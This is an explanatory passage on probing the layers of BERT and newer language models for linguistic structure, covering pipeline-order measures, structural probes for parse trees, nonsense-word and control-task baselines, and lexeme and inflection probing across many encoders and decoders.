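Niu and colleagues measured how well BERT's layers follow the pipeline order with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. They ranked the surface tests 1, the syntactic tests 2 and the semantic tests 3, and compared these ranks with the layer that did best on each test. The correlation was 0.596, but it fell to 0.269 without the two surface tests. When they instead gave each test a different layer, choosing the assignment with the best combined accuracy, the correlation was 0.455 with the surface tests and 0.049 without them.

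These figures depend on which tests count as semantic. One of the paper's reviewers objected that tense and the number of the subject or object arguably belong to grammar, and Niu and colleagues agreed. Moving those three tests to the syntactic group raises the lower correlation from 0.269 to 0.60, which appears to fit the pipeline much better. But that leaves only two semantic tests, and picking two of these eight at random would give a correlation at least as high about one time in nine. Ten tests are too few to separate syntax from meaning in this way.

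### Two ways to average layers

Tenney and colleagues tested the pipeline more directly, using eight tasks in which a probe receives the hidden states of one or two spans of text and predicts a label. In six of the tasks, the probe predicts parts of speech, constituents, dependencies (grammatical links between words, such as a subject and its verb), entity types, semantic roles and coreference. In the seventh, semantic proto-roles, it predicts properties of a participant, such as whether it acts deliberately. In the eighth, it predicts how two things are related, for example whether one is the destination of the other.

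The probe receives no tokens outside the spans, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must come through BERT's hidden states. The main experiments used a frozen 24-layer BERT-large, with F1 as the metric for every task.

The first measure of depth uses the scalar mix, the learned weighted average of layers. After training a probe on all the layers together, the researchers took the mix's weights s(0) to s(L) and computed their centre of gravity:

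centre of gravity = 0 × s(0) + 1 × s(1) + … + L × s(L)

For the second measure they trained a series of probes. The first could use only layer 0, the next could use layers 0 and 1, and so on up to all of them. The gain at layer l, written Δ(l), is the F1 score of the probe that can use layers 0 to l minus the score of the probe that stops one layer earlier. The expected layer averages the layer numbers, weighted by these gains:

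expected layer = [1 × Δ(1) + 2 × Δ(2) + … + L × Δ(L)] / [Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(L)]

This is roughly the layer at which the probe first gets an example right, excluding examples it already gets right from the embeddings and those it gets right at no layer.

Suppose a model has three layers above the embeddings, and a task's weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 on layers 0 to 3. The centre of gravity is 0 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.9. If the gains at layers 1, 2 and 3 are 8, 1 and 1 points, the expected layer is (8 + 2 + 3) / 10 = 1.3. The two results are compatible. Layer 1 is enough for most of the examples, but the full probe still gives layers 2 and 3 more weight than layer 1, partly because those layers include what layer 1 added.

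Both averages can be misleading. Equal weights of 0.25 give a centre of 1.5, which looks like a location in the middle of the model even though nothing is localised. Putting half the weight on layer 0 and half on layer 3 also gives 1.5. Tenney and colleagues therefore also reported how far the weights and gains differed from uniform, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when every layer counts equally. An extra layer sometimes makes a probe worse, and the resulting negative gain can distort the expected layer. If the gains in the example were 8, 1 and −1, the expected layer would be 7/8, which is below layer 1.

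### Early gains and a sentence about Toronto

On average, the tasks followed this order: part of speech, constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Tenney and colleagues found the same general order in the 12-layer BERT-base, with each task at about the same relative depth.

Entity types fit less well. The paper's abstract places them between parsing and semantic roles, but the paper's list of tasks in "a natural progression" omits them. A later replication, *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim, 2020), summarises the same results with entities before dependencies. Many entity labels needed only layer 1, while others kept improving far up the model. Tenney and colleagues suggest that the late gains come from finer distinctions, such as whether a name refers to a place with a government or an organisation. For NER, the pipeline therefore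 suggests a layer in the lower half, though harder names may need a higher one.

Niu and colleagues report that the largest gain came within the first four layers for all eight tasks, and at layer 1 for six of them. The mixing weights were highest much later, around layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts, since a probe can guess many labels from simple statistics. Using the embeddings alone, a probe correctly predicted 89 per cent of part-of-speech tags. It even linked "him" to "the hurt man" in "he saw the hurt man, but he went around him", although coreference is supposed to be the last step in the pipeline.

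Semantic information was also harder to locate in specific layers than grammatical information. For proto-roles and relations, the mixing weights were close to uniform and performance improved gradually across nearly all layers. The researchers left open whether BERT represents these properties poorly or whether meaning is harder to localise.

Individual sentences can break this order. One begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", where Toronto is a baseball team. In BERT-base, the entity probes changed Toronto's label from place to organisation between layers 3 and 7, according to a conference poster by Tenney and colleagues. By layer 2 or 3, the semantic-role probes had already labelled Toronto as the one getting "smoked". The probes followed the usual order on another sentence, which begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview", where China Today is a television network.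 The label for "today" changed from common to proper noun at layers 3 to 5, the entity label changed from date to organisation at layers 4 to 5, and the semantic role followed at layers 6 to 9.

Tenney and colleagues interpret the first example as BERT using the semantic role to correct the entity type. That is plausible, but the experiment shows only which label settled first. In a real pipeline, each step uses the output of earlier steps. Testing for this requires removing the earlier information, as later experiments do by erasing part of speech and entity type. The researchers also chose these sentences from a set they had filtered for ambiguity, so the examples show that BERT can depart from the pipeline order, but not how often it does.

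### Do the averages support the order?

Niu and colleagues put all eight tasks in pipeline order, with proto-roles and relations last, and tested how well that order correlated with two measures. It correlated weakly with the centre of gravity (r = 0.319, p = 0.44) and very strongly with the expected layer (r = 0.933, p = 0.0005).

Proto-roles and relations probably explain much of this difference. The proposed order puts these two tasks last, but their weights are nearly uniform, so their centres fall near the middle of the model. In a 24-layer model, uniform weights give a centre of 12. The weak correlation is therefore not strong evidence against the order of the other six tasks.

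But the strong correlation has a similar weakness, because a task's expected layer also depends on how evenly its gains are spread. A task whose gains are equal at all 24 layers has an expected layer of 12.5. A task that makes 80 per cent of its gains at layer 1 and spreads the rest evenly over layers 2 to 24 has an expected layer of 3.4, even though both tasks start improving at layer 1 and stop at layer 24. Niu and colleagues found that this evenness correlates with the pipeline order nearly as strongly as the expected layer does (r = −0.869 for the divergence from a uniform spread). They argue that the data are equally consistent with grammar and meaning developing in parallel throughout BERT, with the gains for meaning spread more evenly.

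They also object to averaging layer numbers because they see the numbers as ordinal, like places in a race: layer 4 comes after layer 2, but that doesn't make it twice as deep. This seems slightly too strict, because it is sensible to ask how many layers a task takes on average. But an average treats the step from layer 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 20 to 21, and those layers may not do similar amounts of processing.

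Niu and colleagues instead ranked each task's gains by size and measured whether the gains shrank with depth. A high score means most of the improvement comes early.

| Task, in pipeline order | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.659 |
| Constituents | 0.413 |
| Dependencies | 0.493 |
| Entity types | 0.377 |
| Semantic roles | 0.333 |
| Coreference | 0.428 |
| Proto-roles | 0.370 |
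| Relations | 0.261 |

These scores still correlate strongly with the pipeline order (r = −0.793, p = 0.02), so the trend remains despite the objection to averages. But much of the trend comes from the two ends of the table, and not every task fits the order. Coreference, for example, looks shallower than constituents, though it should come much later.

### GridLoc: different weights for every sentence

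A scalar mix has one set of weights per task, so it can't show whether the most useful layers differ between sentences. Niu and colleagues built a probe called GridLoc that computes new weights for each sentence. At every layer, a small recurrent network reads the hidden states of all the tokens and gives each token a weight. The weighted sum of the tokens gives one vector for that layer. A second set of weights combines the layers' vectors, and a classifier uses the result to predict the label. All the parts train together, and afterwards the researchers can see which tokens and layers received the most weight.

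They applied GridLoc to BERT-base and the ten sentence tests that Jawahar and colleagues had used. For each test, they trained it from 20 random seeds and recorded 30 rounds of training with each seed, which gave 600 sets of results. Across these, the rank correlation between the top layer and the three groups was 0.503, and it fell to 0.134 without the surface tests. That is a little lower than in the original data, and it comes from a different method and far more runs.

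The layer that mattered most varied from sentence to sentence. Its standard deviation ranged from 0.58 layers for tree depth to 2.36 for tense, and in six of the ten tests it was more than one layer. It also varied with the random seed. For detecting swapped neighbouring words, it was 2.16 layers with one seed and 0.78 with another. In one run, the weights took about 15 rounds of training to settle.

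Some of this instability is to be expected, because neighbouring layers of a transformer share most of their content. A classifier may do equally well with most of its weight on layer 7 or layer 8, and the choice between them can depend on chance. This makes the seed results weaker evidence about BERT itself, but it also means that a single run can't pin a task to one layer.

Token positions were much more stable. In nearly every sentence, GridLoc gave the most weight to the same token at every layer, and these tokens made linguistic sense: the verb for tense, the subject noun for the subject's number, and the conjunction for swapped clauses. Tree depth was the exception, and its best layer depended on the part of speech, averaging 3.2 for prepositions, 5.0 for verbs and 7.3 for nouns. In a strict pipeline, all parts of speech should become available at about the same stage. It isn't clear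 why the best layer varies, and researchers dispute whether attention weights show what a classifier relies on.

### Distance between words and choice of labels

A task's apparent depth also depends on the examples used to measure it. Jawahar and colleagues tested whether a classifier could use each layer of BERT to predict if a verb should be singular or plural. Some sentences had misleading nouns between the subject and its verb, such as the singular "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". Without such nouns, accuracy was 90.9 per cent at layer 1 and peaked at 95.7 per cent at layer 8. With four of them, it was 20 per cent at layer 1 and peaked at 48.9 per cent at layer 9. The grammatical rule is the same in both cases, but the later layers improve accuracy much more on the harder examples.

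Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, studied this effect in seven of Tenney and colleagues' tasks, leaving out part of speech. For each example, they measured the context length: the length of the span or, if there were two spans, the distance from the start of the first to the end of the second. They computed the expected layer in BERT-base separately for examples with short and long contexts.

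Dependencies had a lower expected layer than entity types at every range of lengths. But if all the dependency examples have lengths of nine or more and all the entities have lengths of three to five, dependencies have the higher expected layer. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. It could matter in practice because dependencies often link distant words, while most names are short. The order of these two tasks may therefore depend as much on the datasets as on BERT.

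Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks by varying the mix of lengths for each task. Seven tasks have 5,040 possible rankings, so varying the lengths cannot produce most of them, and some of the 196 require unusual data. Their results show that one set of averages cannot establish a fixed order, but some differences between tasks may still be real.

Linguists disagree about how to label semantic roles, and the choice of scheme can also change which layers a probe draws on. Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) found this in *A Matter of Framing* by probing multilingual BERT with three schemes on the same English and German sentences. For someone who buys something, PropBank uses a numbered label (Arg0), VerbNet uses a general role such as Agent, and FrameNet uses a role specific to the situation, such as Buyer. The English data had 5 PropBank labels, 23 VerbNet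 labels and 189 FrameNet labels. Tenney and colleagues had used PropBank, the closest of the three to syntax, so their finding that semantic roles come soon after parsing may partly reflect that choice.

### Dutch, multilingual and other encoders

De Vries and colleagues repeated the layer comparison on BERTje, a Dutch BERT, and on multilingual BERT, which Google trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. They used Dutch data for four tasks: part of speech, dependencies, entity types and coreference. Both models showed roughly the same order as English BERT, with the most useful layers usually between 5 and 9 of 12. Multilingual BERT's weights peaked earlier than BERTje's on every task. The two part-of-speech datasets, one from Wikipedia and one from news, gave very similar weights, which suggests that the choice of text had little effect.

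The scores behind the order are sometimes very close together, though. For entity types, the lowest and highest accuracies in the whole comparison were 97.9 and 99.1 per cent, partly because many of the test spans were not names. All the layers together therefore improved accuracy by only about one point. For coreference, the improvement was much larger, from 63.0 to 72.9 per cent.

De Vries and colleagues then examined one step of the pipeline, part-of-speech tagging, in more detail. They trained 26 probes, one for each of the 13 sets of vectors in each model. All 26 were right on 85 per cent of the test words. On the remaining 1,720, the results varied by part of speech. Nouns and names were recognisable early, accuracy on verbs kept improving for longer, and adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in the later layers. Scores for closed classes, such as pronouns and determiners,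 rose until about layer 6 and then stayed level. Errors could also disappear and then return in a later layer. For example, probes on BERTje misclassified the Dutch word "maar" ("but") in one sentence at layers 4, 5 and 10, but not at the layers in between. The researchers concluded that combining several layers is better than picking the one with the best overall score.

Models trained on different tasks encode the same information at different depths. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) compares 12-layer versions of BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA. XLNet learns to predict words in shuffled orders, while ELECTRA learns to detect which words another model has replaced.

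Fayyaz and colleagues avoided mixing weights because XLNet's embeddings (layer 0) are much shorter vectors than its later hidden states. A probe can give layer 0 a large weight just to make up for this, and they argue that this misled an earlier study of XLNet. BERT's vectors vary much less in length, so the problem is smaller for Tenney and colleagues' results. Fayyaz and colleagues instead measured compression, which is how many times fewer bits it takes to transmit the labels when a probe can use a layer's hidden states. Compression reflects the effort of training the probe as well as its errors, and a layer that doesn't help scores 1.

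Linguistic information was concentrated in earlier layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in later layers in ELECTRA. The compression score for dependencies peaked at layer 6 in XLNet and at layer 8 in BERT and ELECTRA. The models differed more after the peak. By the last layer, XLNet's score had fallen to 51 per cent of its peak, BERT's to 73 per cent and ELECTRA's to 84 per cent. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that BERT and XLNet lose linguistic information near the top because they have to turn their hidden states back into specific words, which ELECTRA doesn't. If so, the average depth of linguistic information partly reflects how a model produces its output, as well as where the information becomes available.

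### Which part of the claim survives

Surface features of a sentence become available in BERT before most grammar and meaning, and part of speech also tends to come early. Tasks that need more context, such as coreference, usually gain more from later layers. The evidence doesn't support a clear boundary between syntactic and semantic layers, or a fixed place for entity types between parsing and semantic roles. The pipeline is a reason to start below the top of the model when choosing a layer for named entity recognition, but it can't replace testing layers on the task.

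A loose ordering also appears in much larger and newer models. *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) probed five encoders and five decoders, the largest with 32 billion parameters, for 58 properties of words. Usage properties such as word frequency peaked in earlier layers than properties such as concreteness and emotional tone. When each word's vectors were averaged over 50 sentences, the orderings in every pair of models correlated above 0.30, and some pairs of the same type exceeded 0.70.

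These are properties of words rather than steps in a pipeline, but they were not sharply localised either. With vectors taken from sentences, selectivity stayed at 80 to 90 per cent of its peak through much of the network. When the researchers gave the models each word on its own, the peaks moved later and became more pronounced. So where a property appeared to be located depended partly on how the researchers extracted the vectors.

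*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles, 56 of which report where probes recovered syntax best. This was most often in the middle layers, although these studies usually described syntactic information as stronger there, not as found only there. BERT and its variants account for 58 per cent of all the results in the review, and only 13 per cent of the articles compare encoders with decoders.

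## Parse trees in the middle layers of BERT

The probe in Tenney and colleagues' dependency task was given two words that annotators had already linked and only had to label the link, so a good score doesn't show that a layer contains the grammatical structure of a whole sentence. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for complete sentence trees in BERT's hidden states and recovered them best from layers a little past the middle.

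### Distance in a dependency tree

A dependency tree links every word in a sentence, except one word called the root, to another word called its head. In "dogs chased cats", "chased" is the root and the head of both "dogs" and "cats". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "dogs" and "cats" are each one link from "chased" and two links from each other.

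Tree distance can be very different from distance in the text. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the same work, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The word "store" comes immediately before "was" but is four steps from it in the tree, through "to", "ran" and "chef". "Chef" is six places before "was" but only one step away in the tree. A model that used the nearest noun as the subject of "was" would predict a continuation about an empty store, so tracking the tree could help it predict the next words.

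The distances between all pairs of words are enough to rebuild the parse tree, because words at distance 1 are directly linked. The distances don't show which word in each linked pair is the head.

### A linear map that turns vectors into trees

Hewitt and Manning's structural probe is a single matrix, B, that maps each word's hidden state to a new vector. The squared distance between two mapped vectors should equal the distance between the words in the tree:

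d(i, j)² = ‖B(h(i) − h(j))‖²

Here h(i) and h(j) are the hidden states of words i and j at one layer. Training adjusts B to minimise the absolute difference between this number and the true tree distance, averaged over all pairs of words in each sentence. The same B is used for every sentence, and the language model's weights stay fixed.

Suppose that "dogs", "chased" and "cats" have the hidden states (1, 0, 5), (0, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 9), and that the third number is unrelated to grammar. The squared distances are 10 for dogs–chased, 50 for chased–cats and 18 for dogs–cats, which don't match the distances in the parse tree. A matrix B that drops the third number maps the words to (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1). The squared distances become 1, 1 and 2, the same as the distances in the tree.

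Ordinary distances would not fit as well, since the distance from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is about 1.41 rather than 2. Putting the three words on a straight line would fix this example, but no arrangement works for a verb with three dependents. Each dependent would have to be 1 from the verb and 2 from the other two dependents, so every pair would have to sit on opposite sides of the verb, which is impossible for three words. With squared distances, any tree fits exactly if each link gets its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. This may be part of the reason squared distances worked better in practice for Hewitt and Manning, who left the question open.

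The predicted tree is the minimum spanning tree of the predicted distances, which is the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. The usual score is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the percentage of true links that appear in the predicted tree. In the example, the raw hidden states would give the links dogs–chased and dogs–cats, which include one of the two true links, so the UUAS is 50. Applying B raises it to 100.

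### BERT's scores and the baselines

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested the probe on the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed newspaper text. They also trained a second probe so that the squared length of each word's mapped vector would equal the word's depth in the tree, and checked how often this probe identified the root.

| Vectors given to the probe | UUAS | Correlation with true distances | Root found (%) |
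|---|---|---|---|
| None: each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| The same, averaged with nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| The same, through an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 of 12 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 of 24 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |
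| BERT-large, layer 16 of 24 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 |

Linking each word to the next recovers almost half of the tree, because so many grammatical links join neighbours. The untrained layer does better still, because its random weights mix information from nearby words into each vector, and the probe can learn some common attachments from that mixture. BERT-large's 82.5 is therefore best compared with the untrained layer's 59.8 rather than with zero. The comparison isn't perfect, because the untrained network is recurrent, not a BERT with random weights.

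The best layers for recovering parse trees are 58 per cent of the way through BERT-base and 63 to 67 per cent of the way through BERT-large. The tree also takes up only a small part of BERT-base's 768-dimensional hidden states. Hewitt and Manning limited the number of dimensions that B could output and found no gain beyond 64 or 128.

The probe tests only whether one linear map can make squared distances between word vectors match distances in the parse tree. Hewitt and Manning expected a deeper network to parse more accurately from the same vectors, but its success would be weaker evidence of how BERT arranges them. The score also depends on the conventions linguists use to draw the trees. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) reviews a follow-up in which BERT and ELMo scored higher in most languages with Universal Dependencies, a widely used annotation scheme,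 than with a close variant of it. In another follow-up, one linear map recovered tree distances from multilingual BERT in every language tested, so the result isn't limited to English.

### Trees for nonsense sentences

A probe could score well without using grammar if it learned which words are usually linked in parse trees. "Dogs" and "chased" are often directly linked, so a probe that learned this could get the link right without using the rest of the sentence.

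Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed this clue from the test sentences of a treebank of English web text. They replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words wherever they had an invented word of the same grammatical type. They kept words such as "the" and "of" and the correct parse trees. The invented words came from a list of plausible English nonwords, with regular endings added. The result resembles Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", in which "the slithy toves did gyre and gimble in the wabe".

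The researchers trained a structural probe and a perceptron probe on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and the decoder GPT-2. The perceptron probe used the same kind of linear map as the structural probe, but learned to produce the correct final tree without having to match every distance.

With the perceptron probe, UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points on the nonsense sentences. All three models still beat the baselines, and BERT's lead over context-free word vectors with added position information was 20.4 points. The results were weaker with the structural probe, which Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored by the correlation between predicted and true distances. One baseline gave every sentence of the same length the same typical tree. On the nonsense sentences, BERT's lead over that baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2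 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

So part of the original scores came from familiar words. It's hard to say how much, because nonsense words cause other problems too. A tokenizer is likely to split an invented word into several pieces, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell gave the probe only the first piece's vector. In a decoder such as GPT-2, that vector can't depend on the later pieces, which may include an ending such as "-s". This could explain some of GPT-2's poor result. The probes also hadn't been trained on sentences with nonsense words, because the researchers didn't have enough invented words to do so. They drew no conclusion about how much syntax BERT encodes.

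They also point out that there are far fewer possible trees when a probe ignores the direction and type of each link. A five-word sentence then has only 125, compared with more than a billion when directions and types are included. Some of the 125 are much more common than others, so a probe can improve its score by learning typical shapes.

BERT's 20-point lead on nonsense is still good evidence that its hidden states contain some grammatical structure that doesn't depend on familiar word pairs. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern in the behaviour of newer models, which did better with grammars based on hierarchical structure than with ones based on word order alone. This advantage shrank with nonsense words but didn't disappear.

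### Distance and nearby nouns

In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes on layer 16 of BERT-large and of two decoders, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. A word's predictability in context had almost no effect on whether the probes found its links to other words. The number of words between two linked words and their depth in the tree both had large effects.

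In short sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", putting three words between the subject and verb lowered the probe's accuracy on the link between them by 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. In sentences such as "The mouse by the cat moves", the probe often linked the verb to both "mouse" and "cat". It made more mistakes when the two nouns were both singular or both plural. The effect was somewhat smaller in BERT-large, whose hidden states can reflect the whole sentence.

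It isn't clear whether the models or the probes cause these errors. Most links in the training text join adjacent words, so a probe learns to favour short links. Diego-Simón and colleagues also suggest that the models may encode trees in a way no linear map can fully recover. An overall UUAS hides these errors because short, easy links make up much of the score. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) likewise found that accuracy varied widely across types of grammatical link, and that the distance between words accounted for part of the variation.

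### Do decoders have the same peak?

Encoding a parse tree is harder for a decoder than for BERT, because a decoder's vector for "dogs" can't reflect its link to the later word "chased". Only the vector for "chased" can reflect that link, by being at the right distance from the already fixed vector for "dogs".

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), Agarwal, Jian and colleagues trained structural probes on every layer of 32 open models with up to eight billion parameters, 21 of them decoders. UUAS still typically peaked in the middle layers, and for most models the best layer was in the first half. That is earlier than in BERT, but the researchers had subtracted each word's embedding from its hidden states to reduce the influence of word identity, and this subtraction may have moved the peak.

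*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (Chen and Chin, 2026) tested 13 decoders from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with up to 27 billion parameters. In all of them, probe scores rose from the embeddings to a plateau in the middle of the network and fell moderately towards the end. Each model's best UUAS was between 56 and 67. These scores can't be compared directly with BERT's 82.5 because Chen and Chin used web text, a different annotation scheme and a 64-dimensional probe.

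Encoders and decoders may still build their trees in different ways. *Derivational Probing* (2025) applies the expected layer, the measure from the pipeline studies, to parts of a tree. In BERT, links inside small phrases such as "the concert" became available in lower layers than links between the main verb and its direct dependents. In GPT-2, both became available at about the same depth.

The same study links this timing to grammatical errors, but with little evidence. Out of 1,000 sentence pairs, BERT-base failed to prefer the correct verb form in 16 and BERT-large in 17. The links to the main verb tended to form unusually early in BERT-base's failures and unusually late in BERT-large's.

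Chen and Chin also found that probe distances reflect more than the number of links. The pronoun "he" or "him" is one link from the final verb in "What did she think he ate?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and their baseline, "What did she see him eat?". In most layers, every model's probe placed the two words closer together in the "think" sentences than in the baseline, and further apart in the "expect" sentences. The shifts were roughly 5 to 20 per cent of the baseline distance. Chen and Chin attribute them to phases, which some grammatical theories treat as the units in which sentences are built. When they swapped the main verb's hidden state between sentences without changing the text, the distances moved as the theory predicts in eight of the 13 models, which gives the theory some support but doesn't explain the other five.

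### Good trees and wrong answers

A model with a better tree in its hidden states isn't necessarily better at grammar. Agarwal and colleagues compared each model's tree scores with its results on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 pairs of English sentences, one acceptable and one not. A model passes a pair if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability. Across the 32 models, structural-probe scores explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in BLiMP accuracy, and the relationship wasn't statistically significant.

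They then looked at individual links that should matter, such as the one between a subject and its verb in tests of agreement. In three of the four difficult test sets they examined, the probe's success in finding the link matched the model's success on the sentence pair only 40 to 60 per cent of the time for most models. A high UUAS is a poor predictor of which model will make fewer grammatical mistakes. However, the researchers didn't change any hidden states, so they can't rule out that the models use their trees.

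Giving models a parse tree from outside helps. In *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs*, Gao, Wang and Ding (2026) added a trainable branch that feeds a separate parser's trees into the layers. BLiMP accuracy rose from 78.6 to 83.1 per cent in Qwen 2.5 7B and from 80.0 to 84.6 per cent in Llama 3 8B, larger gains than from continued training alone. The models may not have been using the structure they already had, or the parser's trees may have been more accurate than their own.

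Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, separated these explanations more directly by testing the probe and the model on the same sentences. Mary is the one who leaves in "John told Mary to leave", but John is the one who leaves in "John promised Mary to leave", so choosing the nearest noun gives the wrong answer for the second sentence. The instruction-tuned Qwen3 14B chose the right paraphrase for 96 per cent of the "told" sentences but only 14 of the 24 "promised" sentences. A linear probe on its hidden states got all 24 right. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the probe's score is somewhat inflated, because they took the best result from all the layers and several combinations of word vectors. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because there were only 24 "promised" sentences across three languages.

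## Word identity and inflection across 25 models

Most probes described so far tested how a word relates to the rest of its sentence. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, tested two properties of the word itself. One is its lexeme, the dictionary word it belongs to. For example, "walk", "walks" and "walked" are all forms of the lexeme "walk". The other is its inflection, such as the past tense that "walked" shares with "jumped". They studied 25 models, ranging from BERT-base to Llama 3.1 8B, and tested 19 in English and a smaller group in Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish.

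A study of 25 models reports that lexemes are easiest to predict from early layers, while inflection is about equally easy to predict from every layer. The inflection result is more secure than the lexeme result.

### A linear probe and a smaller non-linear one

The sentences in the English data contain 54,816 nouns, verbs and adjectives. These come from 7,848 lexemes but have only eight inflection labels, such as plural, past and superlative. The researchers recorded each word's hidden state after every layer. When the tokenizer split a word into pieces, they used the vector of the last piece.

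Their linear probe is a ridge regression, which fits each label's score to be close to 1 for words with that label and 0 for all others. The weights have an exact solution:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

Each row of X is one word's hidden state, and each row of Y has a 1 for the word's correct label and 0 elsewhere. I is the identity matrix. The term λ, set to 0.01, penalises large weights.

The non-linear probe is a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). It computes 64 weighted sums of the hidden state, sets the negative ones to zero, and predicts the label from the result. Li and Subramani reason that if the MLP clearly beats the linear probe, the layer encodes the property non-linearly.

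This comparison is uneven for lexemes. With 7,848 labels and Llama's 4,096-number hidden states, the linear probe has about 32 million weights, while the MLP has fewer than 800,000 and has to distinguish all the lexemes using only 64 numbers. The results are correspondingly mixed. On English nouns, averaged over all layers, the MLP scored 0.78 and the linear probe 0.64 in BERT-base, but in Pythia 6.9B the MLP scored 0.77 and the linear probe 0.86. At the last layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B in German, the MLP scored 0.29 and the linear probe 0.57. The paper's claim that later layers encode lexemes in an increasingly non-linear way therefore doesn't hold for every model.

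### Arbitrary labels as a control

A probe with 32 million weights could simply memorise which label goes with which word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to check for this. The method assigns every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set as the real ones, and the word keeps it wherever it appears. "Walked" might always be labelled plural and "dogs" always superlative. Since these labels have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

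Suppose a probe predicts the real inflection of 95 out of 100 test words. If a second probe of the same kind, trained on the arbitrary labels, gets 45 right, the first probe's selectivity is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50. If the second probe gets 94 right, selectivity is only 0.01, and memorising words could explain nearly all of the first probe's success.

Hewitt and Liang's results show why accuracy alone isn't enough to judge a probe. On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe and an MLP with 1,000 hidden units tagged parts of speech almost equally well, at 97.2 and 97.3 per cent. But the linear probe scored 71.2 per cent on the control task and the MLP 92.8, which gave the linear probe a selectivity of 26.0 points and the MLP 4.5. Reducing the MLP to ten hidden units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its tagging accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, a common method that randomly switches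 off parts of a network during training to discourage memorising, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

The control also complicates comparisons between layers. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second, as in Peters and colleagues' tests, but selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4 points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from word identity, which is easier to read from that layer and helps a probe guess the tag.

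### Accuracy from the first layer to the last

These are some of Li and Subramani's English results with the MLP, with depth given as a share of the whole network:

| Model | Property | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Lexeme | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| | Inflection | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| DeBERTa V3 large | Lexeme | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
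| | Inflection | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Lexeme | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| | Inflection | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Lexeme | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| | Inflection | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The linear probes showed the same broad pattern. In English, lexeme accuracy was usually 0.8 to 1.0 in the first layers and fell towards the last, while inflection accuracy stayed around 0.9 to 1.0. Versions of the same model with and without instruction tuning gave similar curves. Li and Subramani also probed partly trained versions of Pythia and OLMo 2, and found that lexeme accuracy peaked early in training and then slowly declined, while inflection accuracy stayed high.

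The size of the drop in Turkish is unclear. The paper's text gives a drop from 0.95 to 0.25, but its table of linear results shows accuracy between 0.61 and 0.80 at the last layer. Only the MLP scores drop to between 0.23 and 0.44, and they start well below 0.95.

Lexeme accuracy doesn't always start high, either. In Russian, the linear probe scored 0.32 at the start of Qwen2.5 1.5B, 0.90 a quarter of the way through and 0.60 at the end. The first score is probably low because the probe used the last piece of each word. That piece may be little more than an ending, and its embedding can't identify the rest of the word, so attention has to bring in that information from the earlier pieces.

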